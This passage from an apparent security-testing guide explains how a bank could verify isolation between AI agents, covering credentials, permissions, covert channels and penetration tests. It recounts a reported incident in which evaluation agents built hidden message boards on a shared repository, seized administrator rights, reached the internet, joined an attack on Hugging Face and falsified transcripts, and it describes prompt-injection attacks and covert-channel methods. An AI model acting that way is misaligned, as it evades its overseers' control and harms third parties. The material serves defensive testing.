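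A better procedure is to wait until credit can retrieve the note, then have research request it by its exact identifier, by the exact marker text, and through an ordinary similarity search with a high result limit. Research then tries to overwrite the note. The test passes if research gets nothing, its write fails, and credit still retrieves the original note. The bank should run the same procedure between two copies of intake that serve different customers.

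Caches need a similar test, but an entry may expire before research looks for it, so credit has to retrieve the entry again after research's attempt. This procedure covers direct reads and writes. Agents can also pass information indirectly through a shared service, which takes other methods to detect.

### Credentials

The bank has to test whether research can obtain the payment key and whether it could use the key if it did. For the first test, the tester puts a dummy key wherever payments keeps its real one. The script then searches everything research can read, including environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), and requests the key from the secret store under research's identity.

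Searching only for variables with names like "password" is likely to miss some credentials. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, listed every environment variable in a sandbox for running untrusted code and found keys, network addresses and hashes, which led to a review of whether the sandboxed code needed those variables. The bank can write down which variables research should have, then list every variable present and treat any extra one as a failure.

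For the second question, the tester gives research a working test key in staging and has it request a payment to a test account. If the bank ties each key to one agent's identity, the payment service should reject the request. An expired key would also be rejected, so payments has to use the same key successfully right afterwards to show that the key works. Many services don't tie keys to identities, so anyone who has a key can use it. The bank may accept that, but then its only protection is keeping the key away from research.

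It is safer to keep real credentials out of the agent's environment. In the Android version of *RecreationWorld*, the agent sends a dummy credential to a local relay, which handles the connection to the model. A tester can check a design like this by sending the dummy credential directly to the real service, which should reject it.

### Tool permissions

Leaving the payment tool off intake's tool list only hides it from the model. The payment service might still accept a request from intake. To find out, the script skips the model and the list and sends the service a request with intake's token. The test passes if the service refuses the request because of the caller's identity and if the ledger shows no new entry.

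A false pass here would most likely come from a badly formed request. If the script leaves out a required field, the service may reject the request before checking permissions. The tester should first send a complete request as payments and confirm that it works, then send one as intake that differs only in the token and the request number.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for how agents access tools, comes with a program that runs such tests using only web requests and an agent's token. For example, the program checks that the service refuses to list its tools for callers without a token. OpenPort's write requests create drafts by default, so the program can test writing without making real changes. The bank's payment service would need something similar, such as a test account, before anyone could run this test nightly.

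Lists of forbidden commands need especially careful testing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes a study that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A test that tries a command exactly as it appears on the list will pass even if the list is easy to bypass. It is usually better to list the few permitted commands and test that everything else fails.

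### Messages between agents

To find out whether payments really checks who sent an approval, the tester sends it five messages:

1. A genuine approval from credit.
2. The same approval again.
3. An approval with no signature.
4. An approval that names credit as the sender but carries research's signature.
5. A genuine approval in which the tester has changed the amount after credit signed it.

Payments should accept the first and reject the other four. A separate test covers the queue rule, so the tester sends these messages under a staging identity that is allowed to write to payments' queue.

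Each of the last three messages needs a fresh test application that is ready for payment. Otherwise payments might reject the messages because the application doesn't exist or has already been paid, and the tester would record three correct refusals from a system that never checks signatures. The tester should also check the ledger, because a queue can accept a message that payments later rejects.

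Some systems authenticate the connection instead of each message. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent its own random token and checks it before accepting a stream of messages. This keeps out a process with no token. The tester should also open a connection as research and send a message that names credit as the sender. If the receiving software trusts the name in the message, research can impersonate credit over an authenticated connection.

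### Clean-up tests

A sandbox can work correctly during a session and still leave one customer's data accessible to the next customer. Rabin and colleagues cite a study of the sandbox in OpenAI's GPT system, which found that files uploaded in one session were accessible in another.

To test for this, the tester has one copy of intake handle a made-up customer. The script leaves a marker in the workspace, the temporary directory, the agent's memory and any cache, and starts a harmless background program. The tester confirms that all of these are present and ends the session. The tester then starts a second session for another made-up customer, and the script looks for the markers and the program. The test passes if the script finds none of them. A common cause of false passes is the second session starting on a different machine, so the tester should force both sessions onto the same one.

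*Preflight* compares lists of all files from before and after a session, which also catches leftovers that nobody thought to mark. Background programs need their own control. The sandbox in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* has a watchdog that stops the whole session at the time limit, so that no program continues past the turn that started it.

Leftovers from earlier runs can also distort test results. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether code in Daytona could see details of the host's disks, and one result changed between runs because earlier sandboxes had left disk connections on the host. They report a range of outcomes for the affected checks instead of a single result. For the same reason, tests should remove whatever they create, as Davidovich and colleagues' tests do before the agent starts.

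### Fail-closed tests

A system should fail closed, meaning that work stops if its isolation fails. If the proxy crashes, for example, research should lose its internet access. Some systems instead connect directly when the proxy is unavailable, usually because somebody wanted to keep the work going.

The tester gives the research agent a task that requires a permitted website, and stops the proxy halfway through. The task needs to be running because an idle agent would look just like one that had failed closed. The test passes if the task stops, no traffic leaves by another route and somebody gets an alert. When the tester restarts the proxy, the task should be able to finish. The bank should repeat the test in staging by stopping the sandbox software, the secret store and the service that checks permissions, each in turn. It should also repeat the test there with a damaged rule file, since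 some programs treat unreadable rules as no rules.

A start-up check can enforce part of this with little effort. The system in *Parallax* attempts four forbidden actions before it accepts any work: writing a file on the host, reading one, opening an unauthorised connection and accessing the process that controls the agent. If any of them succeeds, the system refuses to start. However, each check passes when the action fails, so a broken check would also let the system start. Davidovich and colleagues include permitted actions in their checks and replace the sandbox if any required check fails. Neither approach detects a control that stops working an hour later, so the bank also needs the test with the proxy.

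### What existing test suites found

Rabin and colleagues' 2025 suite is a convenient starting point for the sandbox, network and file tests. It has 51 short Python programs for Linux: 19 look for exposed information, 17 try to manipulate files, 8 try to communicate with the outside and 7 attempt dangerous operations such as shutting the machine down. The team ran them on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff blocked all the outside communication and dangerous operations, and the main finding was that environment variables were exposed. The communication tests succeeded on an ordinary research laptop. This positive control shows that the programs themselves worked.

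The results are weaker than they look, though. "Denied" covers tests that hit a permission error and any others that didn't return the expected result. To avoid damage, the team also inferred many results from access rights or from safer substitute actions. These shortcuts are sensible for a first look at an unknown system, but the bank can test more rigorously in a staging copy it is willing to break.

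Later work addresses harder questions. According to Rashidi, SandboxEscapeBench plants known weaknesses in containers and finds that capable models can locate and exploit them. Rashidi also notes that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study is therefore unusual. They ran five products with default settings on the same server. Daytona uses containers, which share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system). Three products use microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. The fifth, gVisor, puts a program between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel, and that program handles most of the code's requests itself.

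| Product | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Hardening layers the customer cannot add, of 7 | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 1 | Current |
| e2b (microVM, self-hosted) | 7 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| Arrakis (microVM) | 12 | 1 | 0 | Unchanged for over 471 days |
| Daytona (container) | 11 | 10 | 5 | Current |

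Past exploits have used all 14 kernel features, although a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable. The type of engine explains the leaks quite well, but it doesn't predict whether a product is up to date. Arrakis has strong isolation in principle, and its engine's developers publish fixes quickly. But Arrakis had stayed on one engine version through 12 upstream releases and missed fixes for two serious vulnerabilities.

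The study also looked at each engine's published vulnerabilities and public fuzzing (automatically feeding software unusual inputs to find bugs). The engine in microsandbox had no published vulnerabilities over the previous two years, but it also had no public fuzzing or academic study, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its safety as unmeasured. They refuse to combine the columns into an overall ranking, which seems right, since a bank worried about stolen data would choose differently from one worried about late patches.

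The study's main limitation for the bank is its threat model, which assumes one operator running untrusted code on its own server and explicitly excludes attacks by one tenant on another. The study also leaves egress controls and the handling of secrets to later work. The hardening column is based partly on reading source code, so a zero means that there appears to be a way to add each testable layer. The product might still stop working once a layer is added. These results could help the bank choose a sandbox, but they don't show whether research can read credit's files.

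### A small case

In *DreamBench-SWE*, Singh (2026), an independent researcher, used several of these tests to repair a benchmark that measures whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions on a project. Hidden tests decide the score, so an agent that can read them can score well without remembering anything. An audit of the first run found that agents could read files outside their own workspaces, including the hidden tests and reference solutions.

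Singh then moved the agents into containers that held only the current task and the login files for the model. Each experimental condition got its own memory. If the container is unavailable, the run records a failure instead of continuing without isolation. Three acceptance tests showed that the agents couldn't see the hidden files, couldn't read a planted marker and, as a positive control, could still do their work.

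The network remained open because the agents had to reach a model hosted elsewhere. Their prompt told them not to make other network calls, but it could not block such calls. Singh acknowledges this and claims isolation only for files.

One memory method scored about 0.73 before the repair, 0.59 in an early table after it, and 0.49 in the current results. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because the benchmark also grew from 22 tasks to 60. Singh keeps the early figures only as historical diagnostics and doesn't use the first run as positive evidence. The repair depends on which directories the container can access, and Singh warns that adding one for debugging could expose the hidden tests again.

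## Finding hidden channels between agents

Suppose a bank's research agent and credit agent run in separate containers, use separate database accounts and have no network route to each other, but both install software from the bank's package repository. If the research agent can create a folder there and the credit agent can list the folders, the research agent can send the credit agent a message by choosing the folder's name. Neither sandbox has failed, because each agent used only a service it was allowed to use.

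Security specialists call a hidden channel a covert channel: a route that carries information although nobody designed it to. Anything that one agent can change and another can observe can serve as a channel, so the information doesn't have to be text. For example, a research agent could fill a shared disk or keep a shared database busy, and a credit agent could notice the reduced free space or slower replies.

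Some systems have hidden channels between agents by default. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent examined 14 cases of how people run agents for evaluation, using 15 public code repositories. Agents in a parallel evaluation look independent because each has its own task and conversation, but the team found that a shared network, a writable service or a persistent workspace could still connect them.

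### Noninterference

A hidden channel violates a property called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for computer systems in general. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For two agents *A* and *B*, this means that

$$\operatorname{out}_B(w) = \operatorname{out}_B(\operatorname{purge}_A(w)) \quad \text{for every } w$$

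Here *w* is a sequence of actions by all the agents, purge removes *A*'s actions from the sequence, and out is what *B* observes at the end. *A* interferes with *B* if removing *A*'s actions changes what *B* observes for at least one sequence.

This is stricter than a rule about who may open which file. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, one user can create, change or delete a file, but those actions must not interfere with a second user. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system must always report to the second user that it doesn't exist, whatever the first user has done since. Suppose the credit agent creates a file on a new applicant and the research agent requests it by name. If the server returns "access denied" for files that exist and "not found" for files that don't, the research agent can work out who has applied for a loan. The server would still pass a test that only tries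 to read and change the file.

Rushby (1992) points out in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that access rules describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate. Because noninterference describes the result instead, it applies equally to a folder name, an error message and a slow reply.

The bank can't demand noninterference between all its agents, since intake is supposed to affect credit, and credit is supposed to affect payments. Rushby deals with a similar case, an encryption device in which information may get from the unencrypted side to the network side only through two named components. An action on the first side may affect the second only if one of those components acts in between. In the bank, every permitted chain from intake to payments goes through credit. A tester can therefore pause credit, let intake work,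 and check whether anything changes for payments. Any change means that there is another route. (Rushby adds that it is a separate problem to specify what the components in the middle must do. For the bank, this is the problem of the false income figure.)

The definition covers every possible sequence of actions, and no set of tests can do that. Rushby proves that a few conditions on single steps guarantee noninterference for all sequences, but checking them requires a precise model of the whole system. A bank is unlikely to have one for a commercial package repository, let alone for a language model, but it can still test a sample of sequences. Because the definition compares what happens with and without *A*'s actions, the log of one run is usually not enough, and the tester has to create something to compare it with.

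### The marker test

The simplest comparison uses a marker, a unique harmless string planted in one agent's environment. If the string turns up in another agent's environment, something carried it there. The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate a different random string for each place where each agent might leave information.
2. Before planting anything, search for every string from every other agent. All the searches should come back empty.
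3. Plant each string from inside the agent's own environment, with its ordinary permissions. Then try again without logging in, using a new string.
4. Read the string back from the agent that planted it. This shows that the service really stored it.
5. Search from every other agent, by listing what is there, by using any search function, and by requesting the exact string.
6. Delete the strings and confirm that they are gone.

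The tester should place markers in names and descriptive fields as well as in the contents of files. Besides the message queue, the bank's agents share a database server, a cache, a log collector and a package repository. With five agents, four services and these three places in each service, the tester needs 60 markers for the logged-in attempts. The other four agents search for each marker, which makes 240 searches. A script can probably finish them in a few minutes, plus any time spent waiting for services to update their indexes.

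Suppose the repository rejects the research agent's markers in contents and descriptive fields but accepts the one in a name, and all four other agents find it. Because each marker is different, the bank knows immediately which agent, service and field to look at. The search also needs a positive control, such as a marker in a folder that all five agents may read.

Wu and colleagues ran a small test of whether data could pass between two containers in mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run commands in Docker containers. The default settings put both containers on the same network. A service in the first container offered three fresh markers, and the second container received all three exactly. The second container had no copy of the marker file beforehand, and an attempt to read the markers before the first container sent them had failed. When the team switched off the second container's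 network, the transfer failed, although the container could still run local commands. Harbor, another evaluation system, gives each project its own network. There, the sender could read its own marker, but the other container could not.

The team gave the second container the first one's address, and no model took part, so the experiment shows that a channel existed but not that an agent would have found it. An isolation test should first settle whether a channel exists, because the bank already assumes in its claims that an attacker can run any command in the container.

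A test can falsely pass if a service changes the markers it stores. A log collector might shorten long entries, and a cache might turn names into lower case or store only a hash of them. It helps to use short markers made of lower-case letters and digits, and to look at the raw entry whenever the planting agent can't read its own marker back. The bank should also run the test between two copies of the same agent.

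### The paired-run test

A marker test searches for a string, so it can't find a channel that doesn't carry text, such as one where the research agent can only slow down a shared cache. To test for such a channel, the tester gives the research agent one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the credit agent's observations predict the bit.

For example, research's script might send many requests to the cache if the bit is 1 and do nothing if it is 0. Credit's script makes ten ordinary requests and records how long they take. The tester resets both environments to the same saved state before every run and chooses the bit by a coin flip. If all the 1s were sent in the morning and all the 0s in the afternoon, the timings could differ just because the cache was busier in the morning for other reasons.

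The tester uses a first batch of runs to choose a guessing rule, such as "guess 1 if the typical reply takes more than 12 milliseconds". The rule then has to guess the bit in 100 new runs. If there is no channel, each guess is right half the time. Suppose 65 of the 100 guesses are correct. The probability of doing at least this well by chance is

$$\sum_{k=65}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0018$$

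or about 0.2%, so there is probably a channel. To make sure that it runs through the cache, the tester disconnects research from the cache and repeats the test. The accuracy should fall to about 50%.

Testing one guessing rule on 100 fresh runs keeps the chance of a false alarm at 65 correct guesses to 0.2%. If the tester instead tried 50 unrelated rules on the same 100 runs and reported the best, that chance would rise to about 8%.

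A channel also has a capacity, which is the most information it can carry per run. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) treats any claim about a hidden channel as a claim about capacity, which therefore needs a number. If the guesses are wrong equally often for 0s and 1s, the channel is symmetric, and with 65% accuracy its capacity is

$$1 + 0.65 \log_2 0.65 + 0.35 \log_2 0.35 \approx 0.07 \text{ bits per run}$$

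At this rate, a 128-bit key would take at least 1,900 runs to send. That is a little over five hours if a run takes ten seconds, or about ten days if research can signal only once per loan application and the bank gets 200 applications a day. A single yes-or-no secret, such as whether credit approved a particular loan, is much easier to send. If the sender repeats it 25 times and the receiver goes with the majority of its guesses, the receiver will get it right about 94% of the time.

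These figures are rough. With 65 correct guesses in 100, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 55% to 74%, or a capacity of about 0.01 to 0.17 bits per run. Another signalling method might also work better than the one the tester chose, so the measured capacity is not an upper limit on what research could send.

### Noise and tolerated channels

Language models make paired runs noisier. An agent may call different tools in a different order when it repeats a task, so credit's observations can differ between two runs even if research did the same thing in both. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection and data leakage, adapts noninterference to agents by treating their output as partly random. The tester then has to compare how often each observation occurs when the bit is 0 and when it is 1, which takes many runs.

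Testing works best when it begins with scripts in place of both models, which removes most of the noise and makes a channel easier to detect. The tester can then put the models back to see how much of the signal survives in ordinary use. A drop in accuracy at that point is only mildly reassuring, because noise slows a channel but doesn't close it.

Because of noise, a negative result is also weak evidence that no channel exists. Suppose the true accuracy is 55%, and the tester reports a channel only for results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. With 100 runs, that requires at least 59 correct guesses, so the test would miss the channel about three times in four. Finding it nine times in ten would take roughly 850 runs. The bank should therefore decide on the smallest channel it wants to detect before choosing the number of runs.

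Some channels will remain whatever the bank does. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that forbids raw data streams between agents and the outside, but acknowledges that covert channels can't be eliminated completely. An agent can still send information through the time between its requests, the length of a legitimate output, whether it makes a request at all, or which of several acceptable summaries it chooses. The paper proposes releasing requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to a fixed size, requiring templates and limiting the number of requests, to make the remaining channels slow and easy to monitor.

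These defences can slow agents down. If the bank released database requests only once a second, an agent that needs 300 lookups in a row for one application would take at least five minutes. The bank may reasonably accept a timing channel of 0.07 bits per run between research and reporting if research can signal only a few hundred times a day and no key is within reach. It would be much harder to justify leaving open a channel that carries whole files, like the one in OpenAI's research environment.

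### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

OpenAI ran training and evaluation tasks in separate containers, and in most of these tasks the agents were supposed to work alone. Many containers had no internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, which it hosted internally. By design, many workloads shared one credential for it. OpenAI's technical report says its network controls addressed risks including unauthorised outgoing traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what models did on the network. It doesn't mention communication between agents alongside these risks.

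Agents wrote their first known file to the repository on April 20, 2026. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. The shared credential already let agents write files and read each other's, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw.

By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the repository, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.

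The agents' activity overloaded the repository on July 4, and responders investigating the outage found the administrator-level compromise. On July 5 and 6 they rebuilt the repository, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or why it mattered.

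Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board, this time by putting their messages in folder names.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that more than 50 agents found the main board within a few hours and posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

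Most of this began with tasks the agents couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the repository was one of the few things they could reach. They could also pool what they had learned on the board. METR found that the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

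An agent that wouldn't start an attack may still join one. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% joined in quickly. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference in a controlled experiment with 20 scenarios and four model set-ups. Agents carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of runs that began with a record of unsafe work already in progress. The experimenters created those records artificially, and the experiment didn't show unsafe behaviour spreading from agent to agent by itself. Still, the bank shouldn't tolerate a text channel just because each agent behaves well when tested alone.

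### Retesting the property

OpenAI's repairs dealt with the routes that responders had found. Retesting those routes would probably have given good results:

| Repair on July 5–6 | Likely result of retesting it | What agents did by July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared credential from new workloads | New containers don't have the credential | Created message folders without logging in |
| Block the known path to administrator rights | Repository refuses the old request | Gained administrator rights through another flaw |
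| Restrict the requests that agents can make | Repository refuses the forbidden requests | Reached the internet with other requests |

On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed, which looked like a passed test. About 35 hours after the last attempt, an agent got through.

OpenAI needed one agent's use of the repository to make no difference to what another agent can see there. To retest this, a tester starts two new containers and ignores the history of the old fault. From the first container, the tester makes every kind of request that an agent's permissions allow, with and without logging in, and leaves a different marker each time. If any marker is visible from the second container, the repository fails the test. The test for the old route is still worth keeping in case somebody undoes the repair by accident, but it can't replace this one.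 The bank should run both after any repair to a shared service, before the agents resume work.

### How far a marker test would have helped

Almost any marker test would have found the problem in May. Within minutes, a tester could have written a file from one container and opened it from another. The inventory alone would also have revealed the problem by listing the shared credential.

In July the result would have depended on where the tester put the markers. A test that only wrote files could have passed after the repairs, while a test that also tried folder names would probably have failed. METR also found agents using other parts of the same repository, including descriptive fields and made-up page names that the repository stored when agents requested them. The first board in July, which appeared about five hours before the main one, used those page names, so a tester who thought only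 of files and folders would have missed it.

METR reports that agents could see each other's package installations before any of them tried to communicate, which would have been easier to detect. A tester could have installed a harmless package with a distinctive name in one container and looked for it from another. Finding it would have shown that the repository didn't separate its users. As far as METR understands, JFrog never explicitly designed the repository to separate them.

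Marker tests of the repository would have missed the files that some agents exchanged through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. Egress tests check for that kind of transfer. Markers also would not have found the software flaws that gave agents internet access and administrator rights. Finding those requires penetration testing, and OpenAI is now building tools that use its own models to look for such flaws.

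It is also unclear whether anyone would have acted on a failed test. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, and the evaluations continued. A failed test with a named owner before launch might have been harder to ignore than odd behaviour during a run. But if nobody had considered communication between agents a serious risk, the owner might have accepted the finding and done nothing about it.

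### Limits of the investigation

The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages cover one board over about five days. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the repository in that period. METR thinks this estimate is consistent with what it saw but didn't check it carefully. The official scope began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the message boards in May, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13 and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

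Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, so they relied on data OpenAI provided, including about 1,300 transcripts. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted in the report.

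The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators took a while to notice, and METR can't rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

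Agents had also falsified some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had made it look as though they ran a different command. METR found only small, obvious trials, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, conclude that transcripts aren't enough once an agent may have crossed a boundary, because that agent can't be relied on to show that the boundary held. They recommend recording the monitoring of the boundary separately. The list of markers and the search results need the same protection from the agents as the bank's other test logs.

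## Penetration tests aimed at agent boundaries

Penetration testers look for software flaws like the ones that gave OpenAI's agents administrator rights over the package repository. If the bank hires two testers for two weeks, it gets 20 working days of testing.

### Objectives

Penetration testers often aim for administrator rights on an important server. This is a poor objective for agent boundaries, because a hostile research agent could read every credit history without being an administrator anywhere. It is better to name the things that one agent must never get from another, and to agree on a harmless proof of success for each:

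| Objective | Example at the bank | Harmless proof |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent's memory | Research changes credit's notes on an applicant | Credit retrieves the changed dummy note |
| Another agent's credentials | Research obtains the payment key | Testers can state the value of a dummy key |
| A more privileged agent's tools | Intake gets a payment made | One cent arrives in a test account |
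| Another customer's data | One copy of intake reads a file that belongs to another copy's customer | Testers find a marker from a made-up customer's file |
| A forbidden network | Reporting reaches the internet | A server the bank owns logs the request |

For the tools objective, the testers should try both the direct route and an indirect one that is easy to overlook. If the payment service rejects intake, intake can still ask credit to arrange the payment. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which an agent without permission gets an agent with permission to act for it. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially susceptible, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a request. They recommend checking authorisation at every privileged action, instead of only once at the start of a task.

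### Written scope

Next, the bank writes down which systems and accounts the testers may use, the dates of the test, and anything the testers must not do, such as overloading the production database. The document also names somebody who can stop the test at any hour and explains what testers should do if they come across real customer data or a working key, which is usually to stop, report it and keep no copy. The bank doesn't own the cloud platform or the credit bureau, so it needs the owners' permission for any part of the test that touches them, because without it the same actions could be a crime.

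Shared services belong in the scope even when another team runs them, since OpenAI's agents built their message board on one.

The bank also has to choose between testing in production and testing a copy. Testers can safely break a copy, but its configuration may differ from the real one. *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024), the PCI Security Standards Council's security standard for companies that handle payment cards, suggests that providers with many customers set up temporary mock customers and try to get from one customer's environment into another's. As a compromise, the bank could do this in production with two made-up loan applicants, which would test the real configuration at little risk to real customers.

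### Starting from a compromised agent

The most useful way to start is to assume that an attacker already controls one agent and test what that agent can reach. The testers get a terminal inside the research agent's container, with that agent's account, tools and credentials, and act in place of the model. Reid and colleagues call this containment testing and distinguish it from adversarial testing, where the testers play an outside party and attack the agent through what they send it.

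Adversarial testing is a good way to learn whether an attacker can trick an agent, but a poor way to learn whether a boundary holds. Suppose nothing at all separates research from credit's database, and the testers try to get there by planting instructions on a website that research reads. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of tricking the model, about the rate Anthropic measured for single attempts, then the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is

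$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The testers would have a 37% chance of never reaching the database, even though the boundary would not have stopped them. If the model were ten times harder to trick, that chance would be about 90%. So the better the model resists being tricked, the less testers learn from this kind of test about the boundary behind it. Testers who start inside the research agent's container would reach the database on their first try.

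Containment testing can't measure how likely a takeover is, so the bank should use its earlier scores for each source agent to decide which findings are most urgent.

The testers also check what hostile text does to the other agents, which containment testing with a person in place of the model doesn't show. They put the research agent's model back, give it hostile instructions, leave the other four agents unchanged, and watch whether any of them act on what the research agent sends or pass it on. Reid and colleagues recommend testing with an artificially compromised agent because probing each agent alone can't reliably show how an attack spreads. Results vary from run to run, so the testers report a rate, for example that the credit agent acted on a planted instruction in 3 of 40 runs.

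The bank might give six of the 20 days to research, five to intake, two to moving between copies of intake, and two to credit, leaving five for writing up and retesting. This would leave no time for tests that start from payments or reporting, which should be noted in the results.

### Access to code and diagrams

The bank should usually give its testers the source code, the configuration and a diagram of the system. Real attackers may have months to work these things out, and a compromised agent may be able to read some of its own code. Without this information, the testers might waste four of the 20 days guessing database names.

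The main argument against this is that the bank then learns less about how long an outsider would need. A diagram can also mislead the testers if it leaves something out. To reduce this problem, one tester can spend the first day without the diagram, listing everything that research can reach, and then compare the list with the bank's inventory. Any service missing from the inventory is already a finding. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that tests from inside a network help companies find systems they didn't know about, and so discover where their process for approving changes failed.

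### Attempts and evidence

The testers look at each service research can reach and ask what research can do there beyond its job, and what that would let them do next. Here is an imaginary example:

1. Research can read every agent's entries in the log collector. The bank knew this and accepted it, because the logs weren't supposed to contain secrets.
2. Credit's log contains a database password that an engineer printed while fixing a fault.
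3. The database server accepts this password from any container.

The testers can now read credit histories from research's container. A nightly test that tries to open credit's tables with research's account would still be correctly refused, and so miss this route. Automated scans for known weaknesses would probably miss it too, because no single step involves a known software flaw. The council's guidance describes penetration testing as a highly manual process, in which testers often use one compromised system to attack the next.

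The testers stop once they have the agreed proof. For every attempt, they record the time, the agent and account they used, the request, the response, and the state of the target before and after. They include failed attempts and list what they didn't have time to try, so that readers can tell a route that resisted ten attempts from one that nobody examined. They also compare their attempts with the security team's alerts. If they made 40 forbidden requests and the team received two alerts, the gap is worth reporting even if all 40 requests failed.

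According to the council's guidance, a test that finds nothing typically reflects the tester's shortcomings more than good security. That seems too harsh for a narrow boundary that works, but the bank can't tell from an empty report whether the boundary is strong or the testers are weak. A positive control would help here too. Before the test, someone outside the testing team plants five harmless weaknesses in a staging copy, such as a dummy key in a file that research can read. If the testers find four of them and nothing else, the result is more believable, at least for weaknesses similar to the planted ones.

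### Repair and retest

PCI DSS requires companies to correct exploitable weaknesses according to their risk, then repeat the penetration test to verify the corrections. The bank could quickly close the imaginary route by deleting the password from the log, but the next password to appear there would reopen it. Separating the logs by agent would remove one cause of the weakness, and making the database reject the credit agent's password when it comes from other containers would remove another.

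All of these repairs block the original route, so a retest that only repeated it couldn't distinguish them. The testers should also try each step separately, first reading credit's log from research's container, then using a fresh test password from the wrong container. Both steps would still work if the bank had deleted only the old password. Finally, the testers spend a day trying to reach credit's data by any route, since the repair may have opened a new one. The two single-step tests can then join the nightly controls tests.

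### IBM Research's two tests

IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and published the results in May 2026, in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. The paper doesn't name the products.

One of the systems tested was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in code on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. A developer starts it by adding a tag to a bug report. One or more agents then locate the bug, one or more agents write a fix, and a judging step chooses among the results at each stage. The testers considered two attackers. The weaker one could read a project's code and file bug reports, but needed someone with more authority to add the tag. The stronger one could also change the code of a project registered with the assistant. The attackers aimed to read or tamper with projects they had no right to access, and to take over the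 servers that ran the assistant.

The testers had the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They write that this access sped up the analysis but wasn't necessary, because a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside. They tested a separate instance in an isolated pre-production environment to avoid disrupting the real service. Even the weaker attacker could run commands on the assistant's server by hiding instructions in a bug report.

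The other product was a platform where users build chatbot agents from ready-made tools and tools of their own. The attacker was an ordinary user. The testers examined whether the platform gave an agent's code more access than intended. They left out the case of a user who deliberately publishes a malicious agent, because that wouldn't be a flaw in the platform. Users could run code there by design, so this was close to an assumed-compromise test from the start. The model identified one request as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran the code anyway. A debugging page also ran users' code without involving the model, so safety training could not have stopped that code from running.

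Once inside the containers, the testers found these isolation failures:

| What the testers found | Routine test that would have found it |
|---|---|
| Both products let code in the container connect to outside servers | Contact a forbidden destination from inside the container |
| The GitHub assistant's container could read cloud storage with copies of other registered projects | Plant a marker in one project and look for it while the assistant works on another |
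| The agent platform kept files from earlier sessions | Leave a marker, end the session and look for it in a new one |
| The platform's container held certificates and internal addresses | List all files and environment variables and compare them with an approved list |
| Monitoring did not flag hostile activity that came from trusted internal services | Make a forbidden request from the container and check that somebody gets an alert |

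Simple scripts could have found everything in this table, most of it within minutes. A bank that orders a penetration test before running such scripts will probably pay for several days of testing to find out that its firewall is open. The testers' skill mattered more for getting into the GitHub assistant in the first place, which required combining hidden text with a faulty command filter.

### What the developers had assumed

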